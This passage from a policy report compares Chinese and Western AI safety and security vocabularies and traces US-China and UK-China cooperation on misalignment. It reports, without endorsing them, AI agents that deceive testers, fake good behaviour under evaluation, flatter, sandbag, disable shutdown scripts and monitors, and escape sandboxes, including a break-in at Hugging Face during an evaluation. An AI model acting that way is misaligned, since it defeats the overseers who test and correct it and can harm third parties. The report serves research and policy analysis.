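The guidelines on agents come closest to regulation. The CAC issued them jointly with other authorities, and The Straits Times reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which makes it look like another technical fault.

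The generative AI standard is the document with real force, but its drafters dropped the early passage on deception. A general AI law might have filled the gap. *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), by Concordia AI, reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft of such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. According to the same report, the 2025 plan mentioned only advancing legislative work on AI's healthy development. In August 2026, a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that research on broader AI legislation was speeding up.

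Officials have concentrated on dangers they already know how to measure. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led set of tests for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre, identified polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails as the gaps in current compliance testing. He did not mention models that deceive their testers, although the framework he was explaining includes them.

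### What Chinese researchers study

Chinese scientists work on misalignment far more directly than the regulators do. In one of many examples, the Tsinghua simulations of early 2025, agents chose harmful actions and tried to hide them.

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Yang Min, studied what it called "evaluation faking", in which a model behaves better because it has recognised a test. The researchers built honeypots, scenarios that hinted more or less openly that an evaluation was under way, and searched the models' written reasoning for signs of recognition. According to Concordia AI, more capable models were more prone to faking. The method can only detect recognition that appears in the written reasoning, so it may well miss cases.

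Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Guo Yike of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and their colleagues developed a way to reduce deception by AI models. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. The model checks its reasoning for signs of deception as it reasons, and the result of this check becomes part of the reward. The researchers measured five kinds of deception, including flattery, pretending to hold the values the trainers want, and deliberately underperforming. Deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8 per cent, which is useful but leaves more than half of it in place. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks honest might also learn to make its reasoning look honest while still deceiving.

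Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu studied how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. According to Concordia AI, they proposed that a person judge a critique of the system's answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. People often found this easier and were more accurate. The AI models of the time struggled to critique their own work in the same way.

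In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Jiqizhixin's *AI失控能否被提前观测* (2026) presented a Tsinghua team's framework for predicting loss-of-control behaviour.

This research shows that Chinese scientists can study misalignment openly and that strong universities do so. None of it is about what a chatbot is allowed to say about the Party. It also provides little evidence of what the state would make a company do with the findings.

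### The dispute between Carnegie and the China Media Project

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment see Chinese concerns moving closer to international ones. Sheehan argued that the vague official use of "AI anquan" was starting to include foreign worries about existential risk, and Singer found "a surprising consensus" between leading Chinese and American developers in the December 2024 commitments. In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied that "China's first priority is control for political ends".

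Colville's case rests on what companies must do before they can release a model. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped with the generative AI standard, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first. Work on the standard had begun at least ten months before they signed, so they knew how the regulator understood anquan when they promised it. In the sample test questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, yet its model, when asked about Taiwan's democratisation, denied that there was any such process. Colville also points out that some Western writers on catastrophic risk include AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion, so for them the censorship is itself a danger.

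Sheehan and Singer published their fullest evidence that October, in their analysis of version 2.0. Besides the text, they cited its contributors, who included experts from the main technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use rather than meant to impress foreigners, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think. Although it has an official English translation and TC260 described the first version as a contribution to international consensus, the committee released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where it would have had a foreign audience, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic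 standards.

Each side grants part of the other's case. Sheehan and Singer accept that control of political content has driven China's binding rules and probably will continue to, and that the government gives development more weight than risk. Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks. They disagree mainly about how much concern over loss of control matters while it appears only in non-binding documents.

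Colville's argument is stronger on the binding rules. The censors have numerical pass marks and a mandatory filing process, while the one passage on deception disappeared from the standard. But Colville wrote before versions 2.0 and 3.0, and a list of models that disable their shutdown scripts is hard to read as a cover for controlling speech. Political control is also compatible with fear of runaway AI because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too.

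The pairing of anquan with development is a more serious difficulty for the Carnegie reading. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told Cao that in the age of AI "not developing is itself the greatest insecurity" (不发展本身就是最大的不安全), though she added that development could not last if people neglected safety. On 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security because advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who thinks this way can take AI risk very seriously and still conclude that China mainly needs better models of its own.

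A decision that hurt a company would be much better evidence than another framework or another evasive chatbot, neither of which would settle the matter. If the CAC refused to register a model because it had deceived its testers, even though its political answers were faultless, Colville's order of priorities would be wrong in at least that case. The standard on grading risks could provide similar evidence if it attached duties to the highest grades. CAICT could too, if it published what the 17 companies reported about their safety teams. If the standards on loss of control remain a plan while companies update their lists of forbidden words every week, Colville will be right. Kimi K3 is already a test case, because a Chinese company made the model and a foreign institute caught it leaving its sandbox.

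## Did Western usage move closer to anquan?

People compared the new British name with the Chinese word almost at once. In the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day Kyle announced the name, the American advocacy group pointed out that Chinese uses a single word for safety and security. It did not go as far as to say that English was becoming more like Chinese, but the case for that is easy to put together:

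1. Anquan covers accidents and attacks with one word.
2. The renamed British and American bodies treat accidents and attacks alike as matters of security.
3. Britain and the United States now put the security of the state at the centre of their AI policy, as China does.
4. Western usage has therefore moved closer to Chinese usage.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that Western governments used to distinguish accidents from attacks. If they did not, their usage may resemble Chinese usage without having moved closer to it.

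### Accidents, attacks and the state

The claim about anquan is true. In February 2025, Chinese authorities twice grouped AI with dangers that mostly arise without an enemy. On 28 February, two weeks after Kyle's speech, the Politburo (the Communist Party's 24 top officials) held a study session on making China safer. According to Concordia AI, the session placed AI risks under "public security", together with disasters, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Three days earlier, the government had released a new national emergency plan, which lists AI among the risks officials must monitor, alongside animal epidemics and irregularities in the financial system.

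Chinese writers also use anquan for problems that neither Western government has treated as a security matter. China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* (2026) reports that at a Beijing forum that July, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping spoke of risks to "livelihood anquan" (民生安全), meaning that AI could widen the divisions in society. *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), divides worries about AI anquan into two layers, the fear that people will lose control of AI and the fear that AI will upset daily life. The second includes uncertainty about who owns the data that a personal agent handles and who answers for its decisions. The editorial calls for separate policies for each layer, so its writers could distinguish the problems even though they used one word for both.

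The claim about the renamed bodies holds for Britain but mostly fails for the United States. Observers have disagreed about what the British name means. The Center for AI Policy thought the institute would confine itself to harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring its condition. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, says the new name reflects "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks".

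The Center for AI Policy was writing ten days before the letter in which Kyle told Onwurah that Britain could not ignore risks from the models themselves. The OECD's analysts were right about what the mandate covers but wrong to call it broader. (They also dated the renaming to January 2025, a month early.)

In 2023 the British government was already interpreting AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, still gives that as the government's interpretation. British officials therefore used "safety" for both accidents and attacks before the renaming. They replaced one broad term with another, so it is wrong to assume that Britain previously lacked a single word for both, like the Chinese *anquan*.

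In the United States, Lutnick was mainly concerned with adversaries and competitors. Carvao wrote the day after the announcement that the emphasis had changed from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to ensure that AI met national security standards without letting those standards limit innovators. Neither aim concerns accidents. The September 2026 accord did cover models that exceed their instructions, but it gave the centre no new tasks.

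All three governments now justify their work on AI on national security grounds. Kyle told Parliament that he was renaming the institute because national security, alongside protecting citizens from crime, would continue to guide British policy on AI. But the governments are protecting different things, because Chinese political security, unlike British national security, depends on the Communist Party staying in power.

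The US and China are more alike in treating technological strength as part of security. The Center for AI Policy saw the British renaming as part of a wider trend towards viewing technology as national power, citing American worries about China catching up as an example. In December 2024 a researcher at a Chinese think tank with close ties to the security authorities published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI's summary, the risks it covers include attacks on AI systems, deepfakes and developing more slowly than other countries, but it does not explicitly discuss loss of control. Falling behind is neither an accident nor an attack, so this similarity has little to do with merging safety and security.

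There is also no sign that Britain was copying China. Axios (2025) reported the planned renaming the day before the announcement and linked it to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a primary goal and to Vance's speech in Paris. If Kyle adjusted his language to suit a foreign government, it was much more likely the American government than the Chinese.

### Six cases in four vocabularies

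An official can use a broad word without meaning everything it might cover, so specific cases are a better test than general statements. The table below shows whether each vocabulary covers six specific harms. The column for the older Western "safety" draws on the British government's 2023 texts and the first *International AI Safety Report*, and the one for British "security" draws on Kyle's texts and the institute's later work. The entries for the US centre are based on Lutnick's six tasks. The anquan column uses both the generative AI standard and the non-binding frameworks. The sorting is this report's interpretation of those texts, not an official classification.

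| Case | Western "safety" before 2025 | British "security" | US centre's mandate | Anquan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deceives its overseers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone plants a backdoor in a model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hiring tool is biased | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a politically forbidden answer | No | No | No | Yes |
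| An agent breaches a government site unprompted | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Three entries are marked "partly". The US centre's mandate covers covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems. It also covers whether a model can hack, but not whether it would do so unprompted. The older texts differ on backdoors because Britain's 2023 plan included security in its scope, while the *International AI Safety Report* treated security separately.

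The Chinese entry for the unprompted break-in is fairly well supported, both by the 2026 framework and by the reaction to the intrusion at Hugging Face. China News Service wrote that OpenAI's models had "lost control" (失控) during an internal evaluation, and presented the episode as a sign that AI anquan needed urgent attention. The victim was a company rather than a government, but nothing in the article suggests that this affected how the episode was classified.

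The older "safety" matched anquan in four of the six cases and partly in a fifth. British "security" matches it in four, and the American mandate matches it in two and partly in two more. By this count, Britain moved slightly away from anquan and the United States moved further. The pathogen is the only case in which all four vocabularies fully match.

The British result depends on what "AI safety" is taken to have covered before 2025. Organisations disagreed about whether it included bias, and if it did not, "security" is slightly closer to anquan than "safety" was. If "safety" already fully covered backdoors, the gap widens in favour of "safety". The American result holds under either assumption.

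A more basic weakness of counting matches is that anquan covers all six cases, so every harm a Western government includes is automatically a match. The totals therefore measure how much each Western term covers more than whether it draws the same boundaries as anquan. A seventh case could be a chatbot that conceals a true fact because the government wants it concealed. Colville would call that a harm, while the Chinese standard lets a general chatbot pass by giving evasive answers.

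A "yes" can also be based on very different kinds of text. In the anquan column, the entry for forbidden answers is based on binding rules, while the entry for deceptive agents is based on expert guidance. The British entry for deception is based on voluntary testing.

### Three ways to be closer

Moving closer to *anquan* could mean three things. A Western government might use one word for both accidents and attacks, as Chinese does. It might worry about the same harms as the Chinese government, whatever it calls them. Or it might want to protect the same thing the Chinese government does.

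Britain, like China, already used one word for both accidents and attacks, so its usage did not move closer to anquan in this respect. It has not settled on a single word, though. The AI Security Institute still writes on its home page that governments have a role in making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", which suggests that "security" has not come to include "safety".

American usage moved slightly away from anquan. US officials avoid "safety" and use "security" mostly for what adversaries might do, which leaves them without a general word for accidents. Siddiqui and colleagues considered the avoidance of "safety" the most notable change under the second Trump administration up to that point. American policy towards China had changed less than the vocabulary. They found a good deal of continuity, including in chip export controls, competition over technical standards and a limited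 willingness to talk to the Chinese government.

Britain's clearest change to its list of harms took it further from China. Kyle removed bias from the institute's work, while the Chinese standard lists nine kinds of discrimination. He also excluded freedom of speech from that work, while the Chinese list begins with forbidden political speech. This is a serious objection to the convergence argument, though the change on bias matters more because Kyle only confirmed an existing difference on speech.

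There is a fair amount of agreement on the gravest dangers, which someone who believes in convergence could argue matter more than bias and speech. But the overlap that Siddiqui and colleagues found predates the renamings, and it also included ordinary matters such as whether a system works reliably and whether users can get information about it. On deception and loss of control, the gap later narrowed mostly because Chinese experts took up these subjects in TC260's frameworks of 2025 and 2026. British officials had covered them since 2023.

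The American list also moved away from the Chinese one, with one exception. The US centre counts Communist Party narratives in Chinese models' answers, which is closer to content security than anything in the British mandate. But the centre only measures political content, whereas the Chinese regulator can keep a chatbot off the market because of it. A model that repeated Beijing's account of Taiwan would also do badly on the American test and well on the Chinese one.

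Both Western governments moved somewhat closer to China in what they want to protect. In 2023 the British institute's mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity". In his letter of February 2025 Kyle wrote about the country, its citizens and its infrastructure, but not humanity. Burnham's proposal for a worldwide compact has since broadened the aim again. The US moved further, because Lutnick made preserving the national lead part of the centre's job, and Chinese officials likewise treat technological dependence as a security problem. But neither Western government counts keeping the governing party in office as part of AI security.

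### Canada, and the Chinese institutes' English names

Canada has kept the name Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its institute works closely with Britain's, so Canada would be likely to follow Britain if Western governments were settling on a common usage. In May 2024 the two governments announced a "Science of AI Safety Partnership", which they have since renewed under the word "security", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The institutes are to share information about the risks and capabilities of advanced models, compare evaluation methods, work on common standards, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating tests. Their different names do not appear to have caused any difficulty.

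Canada's choice counts against a general Western shift in names, yet the announcement contains some of the best evidence for convergence. It uses "AI security" for the partnership and its standards, "AI safety" for a meeting that a Canadian minister had held in September, and "safe and responsible adoption" for the general aim, without explaining any difference between the terms. When people use "safety" and "security" interchangeably, the two words are roughly equivalent to anquan, which covers both meanings. But the British government used the terms in much the same way in 2023, when it put "both AI safety and security" within the scope of a safety institute, so this habit is also older than the renaming.

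The American name is harder to reconcile with the convergence argument, because it contains neither "safety" nor "security", while anquan means both. A defender of the argument has to rely on the centre's work instead, but the centre's mandate covers less of anquan than the older "safety" did. In the next change of vocabulary, by 30 September 2026, NIST had given a web page dating from 2017 the title "Super intelligence", which names the technology but not any kind of harm.

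Chinese institutions were adopting the English word "safety" when Britain was about to drop it. CnAISDA held its first event in Paris on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle spoke in Munich. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford University project, reports that an official list of summit events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address, cnaisi.cn, used initials like those of the foreign institutes. Separate bodies in Beijing and Shanghai had taken similar names in 2024.

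The translators were not consistent even then. On the website, CnAISDA described its partners as "AI security research institutions around the world", although the best-known of them still had "Safety" in their names. Another website, which dated from at least September 2024, translated CnAISDA's Chinese name as the "China AI Development and Safety Network". The phrase "AI security" was probably just a translation of anquan, and it appeared at least eight days before Kyle announced the same term as the new British one.

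The English names do not show that the two sides swapped positions. CnAISDA's Chinese name contained anquan throughout, so its English name is evidence of which foreign institutions it wanted to meet, but little evidence of what its members thought anquan meant. Chinese institutions have also worked with the idea for longer than the English names suggest. DigiChina notes that CAICT, a CnAISDA member, published a framework on AI anquan in 2018, five years before the British and American governments founded their institutes.

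### The renamings in Chinese

The British institute's old and new names are the same in Chinese: "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" both become 人工智能安全研究所. The English abbreviation, AISI, also stays the same. To explain the renaming to Chinese readers, a journalist would have to print the two English words and describe the difference between them. This may be one reason the change seems to have attracted little comment in China.

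The institute's October 2026 announcements provide an example. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported on new technical guidance from the "AI Security Institute". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua covered an article the institute published on 12 October in *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), which uses a Chinese name for the institute that would have worked equally well before the renaming.

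In that article, the institute warned that models can now be dangerous during training and internal use, before any public release. It also said that methods for evaluating alignment and control were at an early stage, so nobody could be sure that increasingly independent agents would behave as intended or that monitoring would detect it if they did not. It proposed eight priorities, including oversight throughout a system's life, reporting of incidents involving agents, and assessment of alignment. An English reader might wonder why a security institute is assessing alignment, but the Chinese term anquan covers this work because it means both safety and security.

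On 24 October, 第一财经's *英国将斥资6亿英镑布局AI安全，防范新兴生物威胁* (2026) reported that Britain would spend about £600 million on AI anquan, chiefly to guard against biological, health and cyber threats. The sum includes £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory and £65 million for developing countermeasures to pathogens. Here too, readers can't tell from the Chinese whether British ministers had called this safety or security.

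The American renaming of 2025 removed anquan from the institute's name in Chinese, which looks like a move away from Chinese usage. A literal translation of "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" is 人工智能标准与创新中心, which does not contain the word. The British institute's new name still contains anquan when translated into Chinese.

Chinese journalists and scholars paid far more attention to the order on "super intelligence". They translated the term as chaoji zhineng (超级智能), which already meant AI with abilities beyond those of humans, so the American wording is as confusing in Chinese as in English. Xinhua's *深读丨美国为何给人工智能改名？* (2026), published the day after Trump signed the order, explained that today's models do not meet the academic definition. The article focused more on whether people would still treat AI as a tool once AI began to discover things before they did.

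In the Yicai article *特朗普为何要给AI改名？*, Feng Difan (2026) connected the new term with anquan more directly. Feng noted that Trump had used it at the United Nations to rebut calls for stricter regulation. Eight days before he signed the order, an independent scientific panel set up by the General Assembly had warned that the risk of losing control of AI was growing. Bengio, its co-chair, said that three conditions for losing control had come together in real systems that summer: misaligned goals, the ability to pursue them, and surroundings that allowed it. Feng presented the accord with the technology companies as the White House's response to these anquan worries. If Feng is right, Trump was trying to change the subject from anquan, which is hard to reconcile with American usage moving towards it.

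The Global Times commentary *改名"超级智能"也绕不开AI治理* (2026), by a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, called "super intelligence" a political banner under which the White House was gathering the technology companies. The researcher saw using the term as an easy way for a company to show its cooperation, and Elon Musk had already renamed SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. The term was also spreading abroad. Earlier in October, 17 countries, including the United States, had signed a statement in Kyoto that included the use of "super intelligence" in scientific research. The researcher expected that anyone who raised present-day risks would be accused of slowing American progress, and urged countries to protect their "common anquan" (共同安全) together. The commentary is partisan, but its point about pressure on critics does not depend on its politics.

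In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, Mei Yang (2026) instead thought the American government was keeping today's industry, which it wanted to grow quickly, apart from "super intelligence", a future risk that it could manage separately. This explanation fits the order badly, because the order applies the new term to the AI that companies already sell.

Mei was more persuasive about the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced a few days later. It brings together officials from intelligence, trade regulation and defence research under one senior figure. Mei compared it to the leading groups that the Chinese government sets up when a national task involves several departments. If the comparison is right, the US government now organises its AI work a little more like the Chinese government does, regardless of what US officials mean by security.

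## Joint technical work on misalignment since 2025

Chinese and Western institutions can work together on misalignment without agreeing on what to call it, so similar vocabulary is only indirect evidence of cooperation. A better measure is how much each side gives the other, which can be divided into four degrees:

1. **Agreeing on research priorities.** Scientists or officials on both sides declare that a problem, such as models that recognise when someone is testing them, deserves study.
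2. **Sharing test methods.** Both use the same scenarios and scoring, so that a result from Shanghai means the same as one from London.
3. **Exchanging results or incident reports.** One side tells the other what a test found, or that an agent has got out of its test environment.
4. **Testing each other's models.** One side lets the other's testers examine a model, ideally before its release.

By early December 2026, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on priorities several times and shared some methods. The American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. No Western government institute was publicly known to have tested a model for misalignment with a Chinese counterpart.

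### What the scientists agreed

The *International AI Safety Report* has the widest membership of the scientific channels. About 30 countries nominated experts to the advisory panel for its first edition, and China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers. The report covers misalignment at some length, but its writers review published research and run no experiments. It gives both sides a common account of the evidence but not a common list of actions to take.

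In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the essay warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems, among others.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to Concordia AI, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were on the drafting committee. The document divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems in use. Misalignment comes up in all three, since testers must detect it, developers must prevent it and operators must deal with what developers miss. The drafters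 also looked for subjects on which rivals could cooperate out of self-interest, as competing aircraft makers do when they share safety information.

The consensus provided no funding and did not divide research problems among laboratories in different countries, so it is hard to say which later research happened because of it.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a smaller and more pointed forum, have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power and deceiving its makers. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025, after both Western institutes had changed their names, and issued a statement titled *Ensuring Alignment and Human Control of Advanced AI Systems to Safeguard Human Flourishing*. Its signatories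 included Yao and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The Shanghai statement is the clearest joint text on misalignment. The signatories wrote that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their developers' attempts to control them. They wanted developers to give their governments strong evidence of safety before releasing powerful models. They also called for research on deception in the short term and on systems that are safe by design in the longer term, and wanted countries to agree on verifiable red lines. Verification would require at least exchanging results, but the scientists had no authority to arrange that, and no government adopted their plan.

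### Papers with Chinese and Western authors

Some of the same people have written papers together. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) took up the red line against AI systems that improve themselves without human approval and asked what approval should involve in practice. Concordia AI's research manager, Yawen Duan, was one of its authors, along with Yang Min, whose group at Fudan University studied evaluation faking, and several researchers in North America. They recommended four safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of the work of building new AI:

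- understand the safety-critical details of how a system is trained and tested, even when agents do the training and testing;
- detect agents that misuse the company's computers, for example by starting an unauthorised training run;
- tell the home government quickly about any potentially catastrophic risk;
- secure the software well enough that neither people nor AI systems can steal it.

This goes further than a list of priorities because a company could act on it. But the paper has no experiments, and under its third recommendation Chinese and American companies would each warn their own government, which would not necessarily tell the other.

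Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University ran joint experiments on "unlearning", a way of training a model to forget dangerous knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that many current methods only suppress the knowledge, which can return after a little retraining. The paper also presents a way to tell from the model's internal representations whether a change is reversible. Concordia AI lists it among its technical news for May 2025, three months after the British renaming.

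Unlearning mainly guards against misuse, so the paper isn't direct evidence of joint work on misalignment. It belongs with the work on shared test methods, because people studying deception also need to know whether training has changed a model or only its visible behaviour.

Publication can also spread methods without any partnership. Anyone can reuse the scenarios in Yang Min's papers, and a laboratory in Shanghai can download Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. Publication is probably the largest channel for technical work on misalignment between China and the West, and it does not depend on what any government calls its institute. It is limited because researchers rarely publish failures and companies publish little about unreleased models.

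### The network's joint tests

The international network of institutes is the official body best equipped for joint testing, but China has never joined it. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, removing "safety" from its name as well, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes a technical activity, and a Chinese testing laboratory could fit comfortably under it, but the change did not lead China to join.

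The members have shared methods and results with one another in three exercises. They tried a common approach on one of Meta's open models before their first meeting, in November 2024. In the next exercise, they tested models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. Mandarin was among the ten, although no institute from mainland China took part.

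The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. One group of testers checked whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and another looked at cybersecurity. They were mostly interested in how to test agents, because an agent takes many steps and a tester has to judge the whole sequence as well as the final answer. Tests for misalignment have the same difficulty, since an agent that disabled a monitor before reaching the right answer would pass if the tester saw only the answer.

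None of these exercises was mainly about whether a model deceives its overseers, so even the Western institutes did little joint testing for misalignment through the network. China therefore missed little of this work by not being a member. CnAISDA, the obvious Chinese candidate for membership, also does not appear to test models itself.

### Britain and China

The British and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Concordia AI reports that Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries. Chris Jones, a director at the Foreign Office, led the British delegation, with colleagues from the Cabinet Office, the trade department and the technology department, which the UK institute is part of.

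Whether they discussed misalignment is unknown. Britain had not published an account of the meeting when Concordia AI wrote about it. According to the Chinese account, both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries, and further exchanges and "practical cooperation". Because the British government often raises the risks of advanced AI, Concordia AI thought they might have come up, but could not confirm it.

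The Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had called for risk testing and assessment a few days earlier. He also complained that "some in the UK" risked overstretching national security in ways that could hamper scientific collaboration. He said this three months after Kyle put "security" into the institute's name, but he was speaking about British policy in general.

Official British-Chinese contacts on AI have continued. In the opinion piece *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, the robotics researcher Liu (2026) mentions a recent discussion of AI in Shenzhen with Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary. Liu asks whether the two countries could cooperate on problems that neither could solve alone. No joint test, shared data set or research programme on misalignment is known to have come out of these contacts so far.

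### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

American and Chinese officials had already held one meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no project. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a promise about what leaders will delegate to machines that would not help anyone find out whether a machine was misaligned.

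Official talks on AI risk then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, but he did not say what it would cover. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit mentions yttrium, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft, but not AI.

The American account of the agreement therefore came from interviews. Geopolitechs quotes a Fox News presenter who asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails "so that AI does not go crazy", a layman's way of asking about loss of control. Trump replied that they had talked about it, then talked about the American lead and the power plants AI companies were building. He said guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", but that he wanted some anyway.

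Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. The protocol would address misuse, but not a model that deceives its own developer.

Chinese experts proposed a wider agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested technical exchanges on evaluation, exercises based on AI accidents, and talks about terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents among the risks that cross borders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange evaluation methods and incident reports, but AI Safety in China quotes her warning that China would not accept assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". These proposals deal directly with misalignment, but they were not government policy, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS criticized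 Beijing for not yet setting out a clear public agenda.

Two months after the summit, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had still announced few details. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, told an audience in San Francisco that talks would help Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and perhaps learn how to exploit them. A Chinese laboratory that heard this might well hesitate to share its test results.

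### The incident channel

Accounts of the next round conflicted. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, a Reuters report, cited two anonymous sources who expected a dialogue in mid-September, which would be the first official talks devoted solely to AI in Trump's second term. A White House official said no such meeting was planned. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the dialogue as having already taken place, at a time when Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

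Bessent also said he had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how it would work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that China had not yet said whether it accepted the idea.

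Within a week, both governments had put a version of it in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, issued after Xi's state visit to Washington. The seventh item sets up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with another exchange in November.

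*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American text with Beijing's English version. The two are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's version shows no sign of such an agreement. The two governments agreed on the channel despite their disagreement over the name.

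This is the strongest written commitment between the two governments on AI risk since 2025. It nominally covers the exchange of incident reports, but neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. A "communication channel" is also weaker than the "notification" Bessent had proposed, because a government can have a channel and not use it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

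Whether misalignment is covered depends on the missing definition. Suppose an American company's agents break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and this time enter the computers of a Chinese hospital. The intrusion would look like an American cyberattack to the hospital's engineers. Xiao Qian warned in May that the victims of an AI malfunction might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington to explain that nobody had ordered the intrusion could prevent a dangerous response. The case would probably be covered under Bessent's description, because it could threaten national security. A model that only hid its abilities from its testers would probably not be covered, although a researcher would learn more from it.

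*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, describes a fuller arrangement in which the two countries would agree on definitions and categories of incident, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review each incident together afterwards. The review is the most useful part for technical work because it could establish why the agents acted as they did and whether other models would do the same, whereas an alert only reports that something happened. The two governments have agreed to build a way to send alerts but have published nothing on the other elements.

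By 17 November they had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Shenzhen

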